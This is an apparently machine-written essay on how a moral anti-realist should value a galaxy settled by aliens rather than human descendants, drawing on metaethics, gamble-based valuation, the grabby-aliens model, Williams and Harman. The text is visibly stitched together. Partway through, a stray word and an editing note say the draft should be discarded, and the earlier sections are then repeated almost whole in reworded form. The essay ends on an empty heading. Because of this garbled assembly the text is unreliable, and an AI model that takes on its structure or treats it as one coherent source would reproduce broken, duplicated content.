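# How a moral anti-realist should value a universe shaped by alien values

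## What is being asked, and what does moral anti-realism say?

How much an alien civilisation would be worth is a question in moral philosophy that involves both value theory and thinking about the far future. Suppose that either humanity's descendants or a species from another planet, with different goals from ours, will one day control a distant galaxy that is now empty. Either would fill the galaxy with large, lasting societies and use its matter and energy more or less as it wanted. Does it matter which of them gets the galaxy, and by whose standard?

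A moral realist can judge a universe shaped by alien values against the true moral standard, which humans and aliens could both be mistaken about. A moral anti-realist denies that any moral truths hold independently of what some agent values or would value, so she can't appeal to a standard independent of both parties' values. The aliens prefer their own use of the galaxy, and humans presumably prefer a human one. To rank these outcomes, she has to use standards that humans hold, or would hold if they thought harder.

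The anti-realist need not favour the human galaxy just because her standards are human. Those standards can concern things that aliens might have too, such as happiness or friendship. Similarly, a man can judge music by his own taste and still like music that other people wrote.

### Realism and the kinds of anti-realism

A realist about something, in the traditional sense, holds that it exists objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, but its price of $1,000 depends on people, because it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. Moral realists hold that the goodness of a future is objective, like the diamond's composition. Anti-realists hold either that it depends on minds, as the price does, or that futures have no such property.

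The distinction is less clear than in the diamond example. A utilitarian who ranks futures by the happiness in them makes value depend on minds in one sense, since happiness is a state of mind. She can still be fully a realist if she thinks happiness would be good whether or not anyone approved of it.

Four families of anti-realist view matter here, and they leave the word "better" in rather different condition.

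Error theorists, most famously J. L. Mackie, think that moral judgements are attempts to state facts but are never true, because nothing has the properties they ascribe. On this view, "The galaxy would be morally better in human hands" is untrue, and so is "It would be morally permissible to let the aliens have it". An error theorist can still call one galaxy "better" in a non-moral sense, for instance to mean that it would contain more music, or that somebody wants it more.

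Expressivists think that calling the human galaxy better expresses a favourable attitude towards it rather than describing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares this kind of expression to a boo, which expresses dislike without stating that anyone dislikes anything. On this account, the word "better" still works properly. Simon Blackburn, whose version is called quasi-realism, even tries to justify calling such sentences true.

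A subjectivist takes "the human galaxy is better" to report that the speaker, or the speaker's group, approves of that galaxy more, whereas an expressivist takes it to express that approval. For the subjectivist, the sentence can therefore be plainly true. The drawback is that a human who calls the human galaxy better and an alien who calls the alien galaxy better can both be right, without contradicting each other.

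Constructivists hold that normative truths depend on what agents would accept under suitable conditions of reasoning. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from Sharon Street's formulation, on which a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, the standpoint of a creature that already values things. "Better" then means better as judged from such a standpoint, so how a constructivist should value a universe shaped by alien values depends heavily on how much all such standpoints have in common.

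Kantian constructivists think moral obligations are requirements of reason that bind every rational being, including rational aliens. Humean constructivists start from the evaluative attitudes that evolution and culture happened to supply, and accept that different attitudes would have produced a different morality. If the Kantians are right, a rational alien species owes persons the same respect that humans owe them, which removes some of the worry about alien goals, though the species could still ignore that obligation. Philosophers dispute whether the Kantian view is anti-realist at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), John Rawls introduced it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. The gap between human and alien standards could be widest under non-Kantian anti-realist views, so the question about the galaxy matters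 most there.

None of the views in these families implies that all futures are equally good. A person can believe that there are no moral truths to discover and still care intensely about who controls the galaxy. Whether she can have reason to care is a separate question.

### Idealised values

People's current preferences are a poor guide to how to value a galaxy, because hardly anyone has a considered opinion on the subject and the opinions people do have may rest on false beliefs. Anti-realists therefore often turn to idealised values, meaning what an agent would value after fuller information and reflection. Someone might recoil from the aliens because of how they look, but stop if she knew what their lives were like. Her idealised values would then be more favourable to the aliens than her present ones. Information could also make her view less favourable, for example if she admired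 the alien cities and then learned that nobody in them feels anything.

The harder issue is whose idealised responses should count. Roderick Firth proposed those of an ideal observer, who knows everything and takes no side. One objection is that an ordinary person may have no reason to care what this observer would think. Any act has countless properties of the form "such-and-such a judge would approve of it". Whether drunken Vikings would cheer an act, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is as much a fact about it as whether the ideal observer would approve.

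Replacing the stranger with an improved version of the person herself gives a partial answer, since most people do care what they would think if they understood more. But two people who begin with different desires may still differ after both are improved. "By human standards" could then refer to several standards, some more favorable to aliens than others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the procedure from one person to a whole species. Humanity's CEV is what all living humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. How much they would agree is an open question. One could in principle apply the same procedure to an alien species, and anti-realism does not guarantee that the two results would match.

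### Putting a number on a future

Ranking the two galaxies isn't enough to determine how much to give up for the preferred one, because the ranking would be the same whether the alien galaxy were nearly as good as the human one or close to worthless. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how difficult a near-best future is to reach, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define amounts of value through choices between gambles. By their definition, outcome A is twice as good as outcome B if a 50-50 gamble between A and nothing is exactly as good as B for certain.

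Other ratios work the same way. Write V for value and let "nothing" have value 0. If B for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of A, with nothing otherwise, then

V(B) = p × V(A).

We can set the value of the descendants' galaxy at 1 and the value of a galaxy that stays empty at 0. A person might then compare the certainty of the alien galaxy with a gamble that yields either the descendants' galaxy or an empty one. If she would prefer the alien galaxy whenever the chance of the descendants' galaxy is below 10%, and the gamble whenever it is above 10%, she values the alien galaxy at 0.1.

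Outcomes can also have negative value. Suppose she is indifferent between an empty galaxy and a gamble with a 90% chance of the human galaxy and a 10% chance of a galaxy full of suffering. If V is the value of the galaxy full of suffering, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V = 0, so V is −9.

The method requires preferences that are orderly in the sense defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, and her preferences must be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. They must also be continuous, so that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Mixing the same third possibility into both sides of a choice must not reverse her preference (the independence condition). Some moral outlooks fail the first condition because they imply that certain futures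 can't be compared, so a person with such an outlook can't give every future a number.

The method also cannot show whether someone gives the certain option a high value because they believe it is a better place or because they hate to stake a whole galaxy on a coin toss.

The definition appeals to an anti-realist because it needs no objective quantity of goodness. The numbers describe the evaluator's preferences, present or idealised. An alien's numbers for the same galaxies would be just as well defined as a human's, but they would be on a separate scale, and the gambles alone can't show whether the human's 0.1 is more or less than the alien's 0.1.

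Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to humanity's future as a whole. They set extinction with no morally valuable successor at 0 and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. Any future above 0.5 counts as "mostly great". A future can score low on this scale and still be wonderful in absolute terms. They conclude that most futures fall far short of the best feasible one. It follows that a 60-40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than being guaranteed any one of many such futures. Many readers will balk at that, and some will take it as evidence that their own values are structured differently.

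### Do aliens count, and how good is good enough?

Someone who says "the aliens would waste that galaxy" might mean that alien flourishing has no value in itself, however much of it there is. Or they might mean that it has value, but that the aliens would produce very little of it compared with what the galaxy could have held.

The cosmopolitan and parochial stances differ on whether alien flourishing counts at all. A cosmopolitan values some features of lives or civilisations for their own sake, whoever has them, including aliens. Someone with a parochial stance gives final value (value for its own sake, rather than for its usefulness) only to futures shaped by human or human-like values. "Parochial" is not meant as a criticism here.

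Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, drew an earlier version of the contrast, mainly to think about how aliens might treat us. They called a civilisation selfish if it places intrinsic value only on its own interests, and universalist if it places equal intrinsic value on certain things, such as life or happiness, in whatever civilisation they occur. The cosmopolitan stance is weaker than their universalism, since a cosmopolitan may value alien happiness somewhat and human happiness more. The parochial stance differs from their selfishness because someone who holds it judges a future by the values that shape it, regardless of ancestry. Such a person could welcome a future shaped by aliens whose values happened to resemble ours, and see no value in one shaped by human descendants whose values had drifted far enough.

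Moorhouse and MacAskill call a standard easygoing if a wide range of futures comes close to the best achievable, and fussy if only a narrow range does. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, in or near the solar system, with little suffering among animals or anyone else. A person with an easygoing standard may readily score this future above 0.5. On a fussy standard it might score a tiny fraction, because it leaves nearly all the galaxies unused or because another arrangement of the same resources would have been far better.

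Any view about whether aliens count can be combined with any view about how good a future must be to come close to the best possible. A cosmopolitan but fussy person might care about happiness in any creature, and also think that one very efficient way of producing it would yield a hundred times more than ordinary contented lives. She would value a galaxy of contented aliens at about 0.01 of what it could have been worth, and a galaxy of equally contented humans the same. A parochial but easygoing person might give nearly full value to any galaxy guided by recognisably human concerns, and none to the aliens' galaxy, however happy they are. Both can object that the aliens would waste the galaxy, but an argument that alien joy matters ought to change only his valuation, because she already accepts its conclusion.

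### How much of the universe might aliens hold?

This question matters in practice only if aliens will control galaxies, and there is a serious argument that many will. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the observation that humanity seems to have arrived early. If evolution had to get through n improbable "hard steps" to produce a species like ours, the chance that it has done so by a given time grows as that time to the power n, so most advanced life should appear long after today. They explain our early date by a deadline. Some civilisations expand fast and prevent new ones from arising where they settle, so a species like ours has to arise before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the history of life on Earth. They use the date humanity appeared to estimate how often expanding civilisations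 arise, and the fact that we see none to estimate how fast they expand. These estimates imply that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, though I would not rely on those numbers.

 placeholder

The draft above breaks off with a stray first-person sentence and a leftover word, so please discard it. This is the complete section:

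## What is being asked, and what does moral anti-realism say?

How much an alien civilisation would be worth is a question in moral philosophy, on the border between the theory of value and thinking about the far future. Suppose that either humanity's descendants or a species that evolved on another planet will one day control a distant galaxy that is now empty. The aliens' goals differ from ours, but either group would fill the galaxy with large, lasting societies and use its matter and energy more or less as it wanted. Does it matter which group gets the galaxy, and by whose standard?

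A moral realist can judge the outcomes by the true moral standard, about which humans and aliens could both be mistaken. A moral anti-realist denies that any moral truths hold independently of what some agent values or would value, so she has no such standard to appeal to. The aliens prefer their use of the galaxy, and humans presumably prefer their own. To rank the outcomes, she has to use standards that humans hold, or would hold if they thought harder.

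A moral anti-realist who judges by human standards need not favour the human galaxy, because those standards can concern things that aliens might have too, such as happiness or friendship. Similarly, a man's taste in music is his own, but he can like music that other people wrote.

### Realism and the kinds of anti-realism

In the traditional sense, a realist about something holds that it exists objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with a diamond. The diamond would be made of carbon even if everyone thought otherwise, but its $1,000 price would rise if everyone thought it was worth more. Moral realists think the goodness of a future is objective, like the diamond's composition. Anti-realists think it depends on minds, like the price, or deny that futures have any such property.

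The distinction is less clear than in the diamond example. A utilitarian who ranks futures by how much happiness they contain makes value depend on minds in one sense, since happiness is a state of mind. She can still be a realist, as long as she thinks happiness would be good whether or not anyone approved of it.

Four families of anti-realist view matter here, and they leave the word "better" in rather different condition.

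Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, think that moral judgements are attempts to state truths but are never true, because nothing has the moral properties they ascribe. On this view, "the galaxy would be morally better in human hands" is untrue, and so is "it would be morally permissible to let the aliens have it". An error theorist can still call one galaxy "better" in a non-moral sense, for instance to mean that it would contain more music or that somebody prefers it.

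Expressivists think that calling the human galaxy better expresses a favourable attitude towards it and doesn't describe anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares this to a boo, which expresses dislike without stating that anyone dislikes anything. On this account, people can still use "better" as they ordinarily do. Simon Blackburn's version, quasi-realism, also tries to justify calling such sentences true.

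A subjectivist interprets "the human galaxy is better" as a report that the speaker, or the speaker's group, approves of the human galaxy more, while an expressivist interprets it as an expression of approval. On the subjectivist view, such sentences can be plainly true. The drawback is that a human who calls the human galaxy better and an alien who calls the alien one better can both be right without contradicting each other.

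Constructivists hold that normative truths depend on what agents would accept under suitable conditions of reasoning. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from Sharon Street's formulation, on which a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, the standpoint of a creature that already values things. "Better" then means better as judged from that standpoint, so how a constructivist should value a universe shaped by alien values depends heavily on how much all such standpoints share.

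Kantian constructivists think that moral obligations are requirements of reason and so bind every rational being, including rational aliens. Humean constructivists start from the evaluative attitudes that evolution and culture happened to supply, and accept that different attitudes would have produced a different morality. If the Kantians are right, a rational alien species owes persons the same respect that humans owe them, which removes some of the worry about alien goals, though the species could still ignore its obligations. Philosophers dispute whether the Kantian view is anti-realist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), John Rawls introduced it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. Human and alien standards could differ most on the other views, so the question about the galaxy matters most for those.

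None of these views implies that all futures are equally good. A person can believe there are no moral truths to discover and still care intensely about who gets the galaxy. Whether she can have reason to care is a separate question.

### Idealised values

People's current preferences are a poor basis for judging a galaxy shaped by alien values, because hardly anyone has a considered opinion on the subject and the opinions people do have may rest on false beliefs. Anti-realists therefore often turn to idealised values, meaning what an agent would value after fuller information and reflection. For example, someone might recoil from the aliens because of how they look, but stop if she knew what their lives were like. Her idealised values would then be more favourable to the aliens than her present ones. Information could also make her view less favourable, for instance if she admired the alien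 cities and then learned that nobody in them feels anything.

The harder issue is whose idealised responses should count. Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer, who knows everything and takes no side. One objection is that an ordinary person may have no reason to care what this observer would think. Any act has countless properties of the form "judge X would approve of it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drunken Vikings. Whether they would approve of an act is as much a fact about it as whether the ideal observer would.

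Replacing the stranger with an improved version of the person herself is a partial answer, since most people do care what they would think if they understood more. But two people who begin with different desires may still differ after both are improved. "By human standards" could then refer to several standards, some more favorable to aliens than others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the procedure from one person to a whole species. Yudkowsky would start from all living humans and work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. How much they would agree is an open question. The same procedure could in principle be applied to an alien species, and anti-realism doesn't guarantee that the two results would match.

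### Putting a number on a future

Ranking the two galaxies isn't enough to decide how much to give up for the preferred one. The ranking would be the same whether the alien galaxy was nearly as good as the human one or close to worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how difficult it is to reach a near-best future, define amounts of value through choices between gambles. Outcome A is twice as good as outcome B if a 50-50 gamble between A and nothing is exactly as good as B for certain.

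Other ratios work the same way. Write V for value and let "nothing" have value 0. If B for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of A, with nothing otherwise, then

V(B) = p × V(A).

Suppose a person values the descendants' galaxy at 1 and a galaxy that stays empty at 0. She values the alien galaxy at 0.1 if she would prefer it for certain to a gamble with less than a 10% chance of the descendants' galaxy and an empty galaxy otherwise, but would prefer the gamble if that chance were above 10%.

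Outcomes can also have values below zero. Suppose a third possibility is a galaxy full of suffering, and she is indifferent between an empty galaxy and a gamble with a 90% chance of the human galaxy and a 10% chance of the terrible one. If V is the value of the terrible galaxy, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V = 0, so V = −9.

The method requires a person's preferences to meet the conditions set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. She must be able to compare any two prospects, and her preferences must be transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. They must also be continuous, which means that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options must not reverse her preference between them (the independence condition). Under some moral outlooks, certain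 futures are not comparable, which violates the first condition, so a person with such an outlook can't give every future a number.

The method also cannot separate a dislike of risk from a belief that the certain option is a better place. Someone who hates to stake a whole galaxy on a coin toss will give the certain option a high value, even if they do not think it is especially good.

The definition appeals to an anti-realist because it needs no objective quantity of goodness. The numbers describe the evaluator's preferences, present or idealised. An alien's numbers for the same galaxies would be just as well defined as a human's, but they would be on a separate scale, and we can't tell from the gambles alone whether the human's 0.1 is more or less than the alien's 0.1.

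Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to humanity's future as a whole. They assign 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor, and 1 to the best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any future above 0.5 counts as "mostly great". They conclude that most futures fall far short of the best feasible one. It follows that a 60-40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that score low on this scale but would be wonderful in absolute terms. Many readers will find that hard to accept, and some will take it as evidence that their own values have a different shape.

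### Do aliens count, and how good is good enough?

"The aliens would waste that galaxy" can mean that alien flourishing has no value in itself, however much of it there is. It can also mean that alien flourishing has value, but that the aliens would produce very little compared with what the galaxy could have held.

A cosmopolitan gives final value (value for its own sake, as opposed to usefulness) to some features of lives or civilisations, whoever has them, including aliens. Someone with a parochial stance gives final value only to futures shaped by human or human-like values. "Parochial" is not meant as a criticism here.

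Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, drew an earlier version of this contrast, mainly to think about how aliens might treat us. They called a civilisation selfish if it places intrinsic value only on its own interests, and universalist if it places equal intrinsic value on certain things, such as life or happiness, in whatever civilisation they occur. The cosmopolitan stance is weaker than their universalism, since a cosmopolitan may value alien happiness somewhat but human happiness more. The parochial stance differs from their selfishness because it depends on the values that shape a future rather than on ancestry. A person who holds it could welcome aliens whose values resembled ours and dismiss human descendants whose values had drifted far enough.

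Moorhouse and MacAskill call a standard easygoing if a wide range of futures comes close to the best achievable, and fussy if only a narrow range does. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it, with little suffering among animals or anyone else. This future may score above 0.5 on an easygoing standard. On a fussy one it might score only a tiny fraction, because it leaves nearly all the galaxies unused, or because some other arrangement of the same resources would have been far better.

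Any answer about whether aliens count can go with any answer about how good is good enough. Imagine someone who cares about happiness in any creature, and who also thinks that one very efficient way of producing it would yield a hundred times more than ordinary contented lives. She is cosmopolitan and fussy. She gives a galaxy of contented aliens about 0.01 of what it could have been worth, and she gives a galaxy of equally contented humans the same score. Her neighbour is parochial and easygoing. He gives nearly full marks to any galaxy guided by recognisably human concerns, and nothing to a galaxy of aliens, however happy they are. Both can complain that the aliens would waste the galaxy, but an argument that alien joy matters ought to change only his view, because she already agrees that it does.

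### How much of the universe might aliens hold?

The question has practical importance only if aliens will someday control galaxies, and there is a serious argument that many will. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the observation that humanity seems to have arrived early. If evolution had to get through n improbable "hard steps" to produce a species like ours, the chance that it has done so grows as time to the power n, and most advanced life should appear long after today. They explain our early date by proposing that some civilisations expand fast and prevent new ones from arising where they settle, so a species like ours has to arise before they come. They estimate n from the history of life on Earth, use humanity's date to estimate how often expanding civilisations arise, and infer how fast they expand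 from the fact that we see none. On these estimates, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The result is fragile. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* failed to reproduce it, and gives probabilities that humanity is alone in the observable universe ranging from under 0.1% to about 95%. Most of that range comes from different ways of reasoning from our own existence. If we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, expanding aliens are almost certain to be out there. If we should instead treat ourselves as a random draw from all observers of some kind, they are probably absent, unless planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support advanced life. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes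 the assumption that expansion would be visible. If machines can spread quietly, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

The models matter here because the value of humanity's survival depends on what would happen to the galaxies otherwise. If humanity dies out and nobody else is within range, the galaxies it would have settled stay empty. If aliens would settle them instead, which is called "replacement", humanity's survival adds only the difference in value between human and alien use. That difference is 0.9 per galaxy for the person who valued the alien galaxy at 0.1, and 0.1 for someone who valued it at 0.9. Replacement can happen only in galaxies that humans could have reached, which Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate at about 20 billion. They also think it very likely that a vast number of alien civilisations exist elsewhere, many beyond the observable universe.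 A cosmopolitan may be glad that those civilisations exist, but they will have their galaxies whatever happens on Earth.

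## Can an anti-realist have reason to care about alien flourishing?

If no moral truths hold independently of what agents value, alien flourishing can seem to be no concern of ours. A sceptic might argue for that conclusion as follows:

1. Human values come from human minds.
2. So human values are about humans and human ways of living.
3. Alien flourishing involves neither.
4. So humans have no reason to care about it.

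The argument goes wrong when it moves from where values come from to what they are about.

Saying that values come from human minds can mean that evolution and culture built the brains we use to value things. Realists can accept this causal claim too. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, supposes that evolution has profoundly affected our normative judgements, and argues that for the most part we can conclude nothing from this about what ultimately grounds them.

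Neither this causal claim nor anti-realism settles what our values are about. If a person can't bear to see a dog beaten, her attitude is in her own head, but it is about the dog. We can call the mind that holds a value its source, and whatever the mind values its object. Cosmopolitan concern is a human value in the sense that its source is human, but its objects include aliens. Anyone who wanted to talk us out of this concern would have to appeal to some other value that we hold.

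Why natural selection favoured an attitude is a different question from what the attitude is about. Selection favoured concern for kin and allies, but that doesn't establish the psychological claim a sceptic might make, that our values are in fact about humans. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, yet parents, including adoptive parents, want their children to be well. The philosopher Michael Ruse, who thinks that morality evolved, also warns against inferring values from evolutionary facts. Nobody concludes that gonorrhoea is superior to the chimpanzee, even though venereal disease thrives while the great apes are close to extinction.

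Some people care only about humans. The distinction between a value's source and its object doesn't show that they are wrong, because a value that comes from humans can also be only about humans, as pride in human achievements is. Whether a particular person values alien flourishing depends on what that person cares about.

### What it takes to have a reason

Someone can care about a thing without having any reason to. Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* contains the best-known account of how caring and reasons are connected. This account is a hard test for the cosmopolitan because it rules out reasons that are independent of what people want.

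Williams distinguishes two ways to understand "A has a reason to do X". On the internal interpretation, the statement is true only if doing X would serve some motive that A has. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever A's motives are. He calls all of A's motives together A's subjective motivational set, or S.

A person can want to do something and have no reason to do it. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. The man believes he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about. Suppose a woman who hates suffering wherever it occurs is about to let an alien city burn because she believes its inhabitants feel nothing. If they do feel, she has a reason to save them without knowing it. Williams adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly directly on what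 the person is doing. Otherwise we should say only that the person would have a reason if they knew the fact.

In his account, S includes not only desires but also dispositions to evaluate things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects, and he sees no reason to assume that any of these are selfish. Deliberation can also change S, since someone who imagines an outcome more concretely may start or stop wanting it. A person who has never thought about alien lives might therefore find, after thinking hard about them, that she already had reason to care.

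Williams's argument against external reasons uses Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If the family tradition is a reason for him, he must be able to act on it, and for that he needs to acquire a motive. A defender of external reasons needs him to acquire it by reasoning correctly, not just by being persuaded with stirring speeches. But reasoning about what to do has to start from some motive he already has. If it could lead him from his present motives to the army, then he had an internal reason all along, and if it couldn't, Williams sees no way for the external claim to be true.

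Suppose a man in Owen's position is indifferent to aliens, and nothing in his S would lead him to care about them. We can call him callous, and Williams thinks such criticisms are often perfectly sensible. But if we add that he is irrational, Williams would call that "bluff".

In practice, we would rarely be able to say that a particular human has no reason at all to care about aliens. Williams stresses that we would have to know a great deal about a person to rule out any route from his present motives to a new one. He also thinks that no fixed boundary separates reasoning from inspiration or conversion, so it may be indeterminate whether someone has such a reason. A reason to help aliens can also be weak enough that other reasons outweigh it.

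Kantians reject the starting point because they think reason itself can supply a motive. Their objection doesn't help the sceptic even if it succeeds, because everyone would then have reason to respect rational aliens, and the cosmopolitan's position would be stronger than Williams would allow.

### Visitors who do not care about us

In his 1975 essay "Moral Relativism Defended", Gilbert Harman considers the reverse case, in which intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth and care nothing for human life and happiness. The fact that an action would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks we would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies, perhaps ones to destroy, but that it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us or that it would be wrong of them to attack.

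He explains the oddity through what he calls inner judgements, which are judgements that somebody ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He writes the moral "ought" as a relation with four places:

Ought(A, D, C, M).

This means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the action that the best reasons support for A. The speaker usually takes M for granted because the audience and the agent share it, but the visitors don't. Harman hypothesizes that M consists of intentions to keep to an implicit agreement with other people. The visitors are not party to our agreement.

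Harman's relativism threatens cosmopolitans much less than it first appears to, because he confines it to inner judgements. These include judgements about what someone ought to do, but not judgements about what ought to be the case. One of his examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who would laugh at a moral argument against killing a bank manager. Harman thinks it a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill the manager. We can still say that such killings ought not to happen, meaning that it is terrible when they do. Someone who ranks a galaxy of aliens against an empty one is judging what ought to be the case, and she can do that without sharing any motive with the aliens. So Harman's relativism limits what we can accuse aliens of, but leaves open how good or bad their galaxy would be.

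Some philosophers think Harman is wrong even about the accusations. Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agrees that it would be senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian. But the hired killer understands us. If a colleague told him that he ought to kill the bank manager, he would agree, and if that sentence makes sense then so does its denial. Lomasky thinks "you ought not to kill him" sounds odd only because it would be pointless to say it to someone who won't listen. Saying it to a third person who was undecided about the killing might have a point. Lomasky seems right about the language, but Harman could concede that the sentence makes sense and still deny that the killer has a reason to stop.

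Intuitions about the case also vary. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes exchanges with his students about invulnerable Martians who have no reason to spare us. Some students say the Martians would do nothing wrong by harming us, and others agree only after he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. Still others protest that nobody could lack a moral reason not to harm people, and Harman counts them as opponents of relativism.

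### Two asymmetries

We may have reason to care about Harman's visitors even if they have no reason to care about us. On Williams's account, our reasons depend on our own subjective motivational set, not theirs. If a woman hates suffering in any creature, she has a reason to relieve an alien's suffering even if the alien is indifferent to hers. People already care this way about whales, which will never care about them in return. She may have stronger reasons to fight the visitors, but she can still regret their pain.

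A separate claim is that the visitors make no mistake when they ignore our welfare. This follows from Williams's account if nothing in their subjective motivational set would lead them to care and no false belief is responsible. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman describes this kind of difference as agents being subject to different ultimate moral demands. A human can therefore think that alien welfare is valuable and that aliens make no mistake by placing no value on hers.

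A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other. A Kantian might say that we should respect rational aliens even if they disregard us, and also that the aliens are making a mistake. Someone who cares only about those who care back might agree that the visitors make no mistake but still feel no concern for them.

Harman's theory that morality rests on implicit bargains might seem to favour that second person, but he offers the bargain as the basis of inner judgements, and a person can want aliens to do well without having made a deal with anybody. Lomasky reports that Harman uses the bargain to explain why people think it more important to avoid harm than to give help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, whereas the rich and strong would gain little from a demanding rule of mutual aid. Lomasky also reports Christopher New's objection that a strong but poor man has little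 to gain even from a rule against harming a weak but rich one. A powerful alien species might be in that man's position, and we might be in it with respect to a weak one, so if all concern for others came from bargaining, many aliens would get none.

### What if our attitudes changed?

An anti-realist seems committed to saying that cruelty would be fine if everyone came to approve of it. If so, the value of alien flourishing would vanish if humans lost interest in it or died out.

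Simon Blackburn replies that "cruelty would be fine if we approved of it" is itself a moral claim, and that we should judge it with the attitudes we have. We oppose cruelty, including in situations where people enjoy it. Kicking a dog is wrong because of the effect on the dog, which would be the same if we felt differently about it.

Suppose that everyone in some world approves of cruelty. That world may have high value by its inhabitants' standard, but it has low value by our present one. Somebody who says that cruelty would be fine there has switched from our standard to theirs, and nothing in anti-realism obliges us to make that switch.

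The same holds for a universe in which humanity has died out and aliens flourish. No human standard exists there, but we can still judge it by the standard we hold now, and a cosmopolitan may judge it to be very good. She can also explain why she would refuse a pill that removed her concern for aliens and left her contented. She wants the aliens to do well, and after taking the pill she would no longer help them. If she wanted only to have her desires satisfied, the pill might be a good way to achieve that.

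An alien can use Blackburn's reply too. If it doesn't care about humans, it can hold that human pain would be unimportant even if its species came to care about it. Blackburn's account lets both parties hold that their values would still apply if their attitudes changed, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

### Mattering without objective value

Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (2006) that realists, rather than anti-realists, should worry about where our values came from. She thinks realists can't satisfactorily explain how evolution's influence on our evaluative attitudes relates to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to those truths. If realists say that our ancestors did better by detecting those truths, their explanation competes with a simpler one,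 that certain judgements led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce.

A realist who met aliens with very different values would have to ask which of the two species had been lucky enough to evolve towards the truth. An anti-realist doesn't face this question, because she doesn't think there was an independent moral truth to evolve towards. She can accept a purely causal explanation of her concern for others and still keep that concern. Street also thinks Blackburn imitates so much of what realists say that he ends up no better off than they are, but Blackburn disagrees.

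On Street's constructivist view, an alien's projects matter from the alien's standpoint. Whether they also matter from ours depends on what our own values imply. We have a reason to care about them if we value the success of other creatures' projects, whatever those projects are, but we may not if we value only human projects.

A critic could reply that mattering from a standpoint isn't really mattering. R. M. Hare told of a Swiss student who was in despair because he had become convinced that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that when people say something matters they express concern about it, and that the student was concerned about many things. Kahane (2017), in *If nothing matters*, points out that Hare may have been wrong about what "matters" means but right that there are no objective values. If to matter is to matter objectively, and nothing does, then nothing matters, and it is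 irrelevant that things matter to us.

If Kahane's conditional holds, an anti-realist should stop saying that alien flourishing matters, but she should stop saying it about human flourishing too, so the argument doesn't support preferring humans. It also needn't change what she wants. Someone who wants aliens not to suffer usually has a desire about their suffering, not about what matters objectively. If she keeps that desire, she still has a reason, in Williams's internal sense, to prevent the suffering.

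The argument does have force against someone who cared about aliens only because he thought their flourishing was objectively good and wanted to promote whatever was objectively good. When he becomes an anti-realist, he loses his reason for caring about them. He also loses that reason for caring about people, and will have to find out which of his other concerns are left.

### Morality on Andromeda

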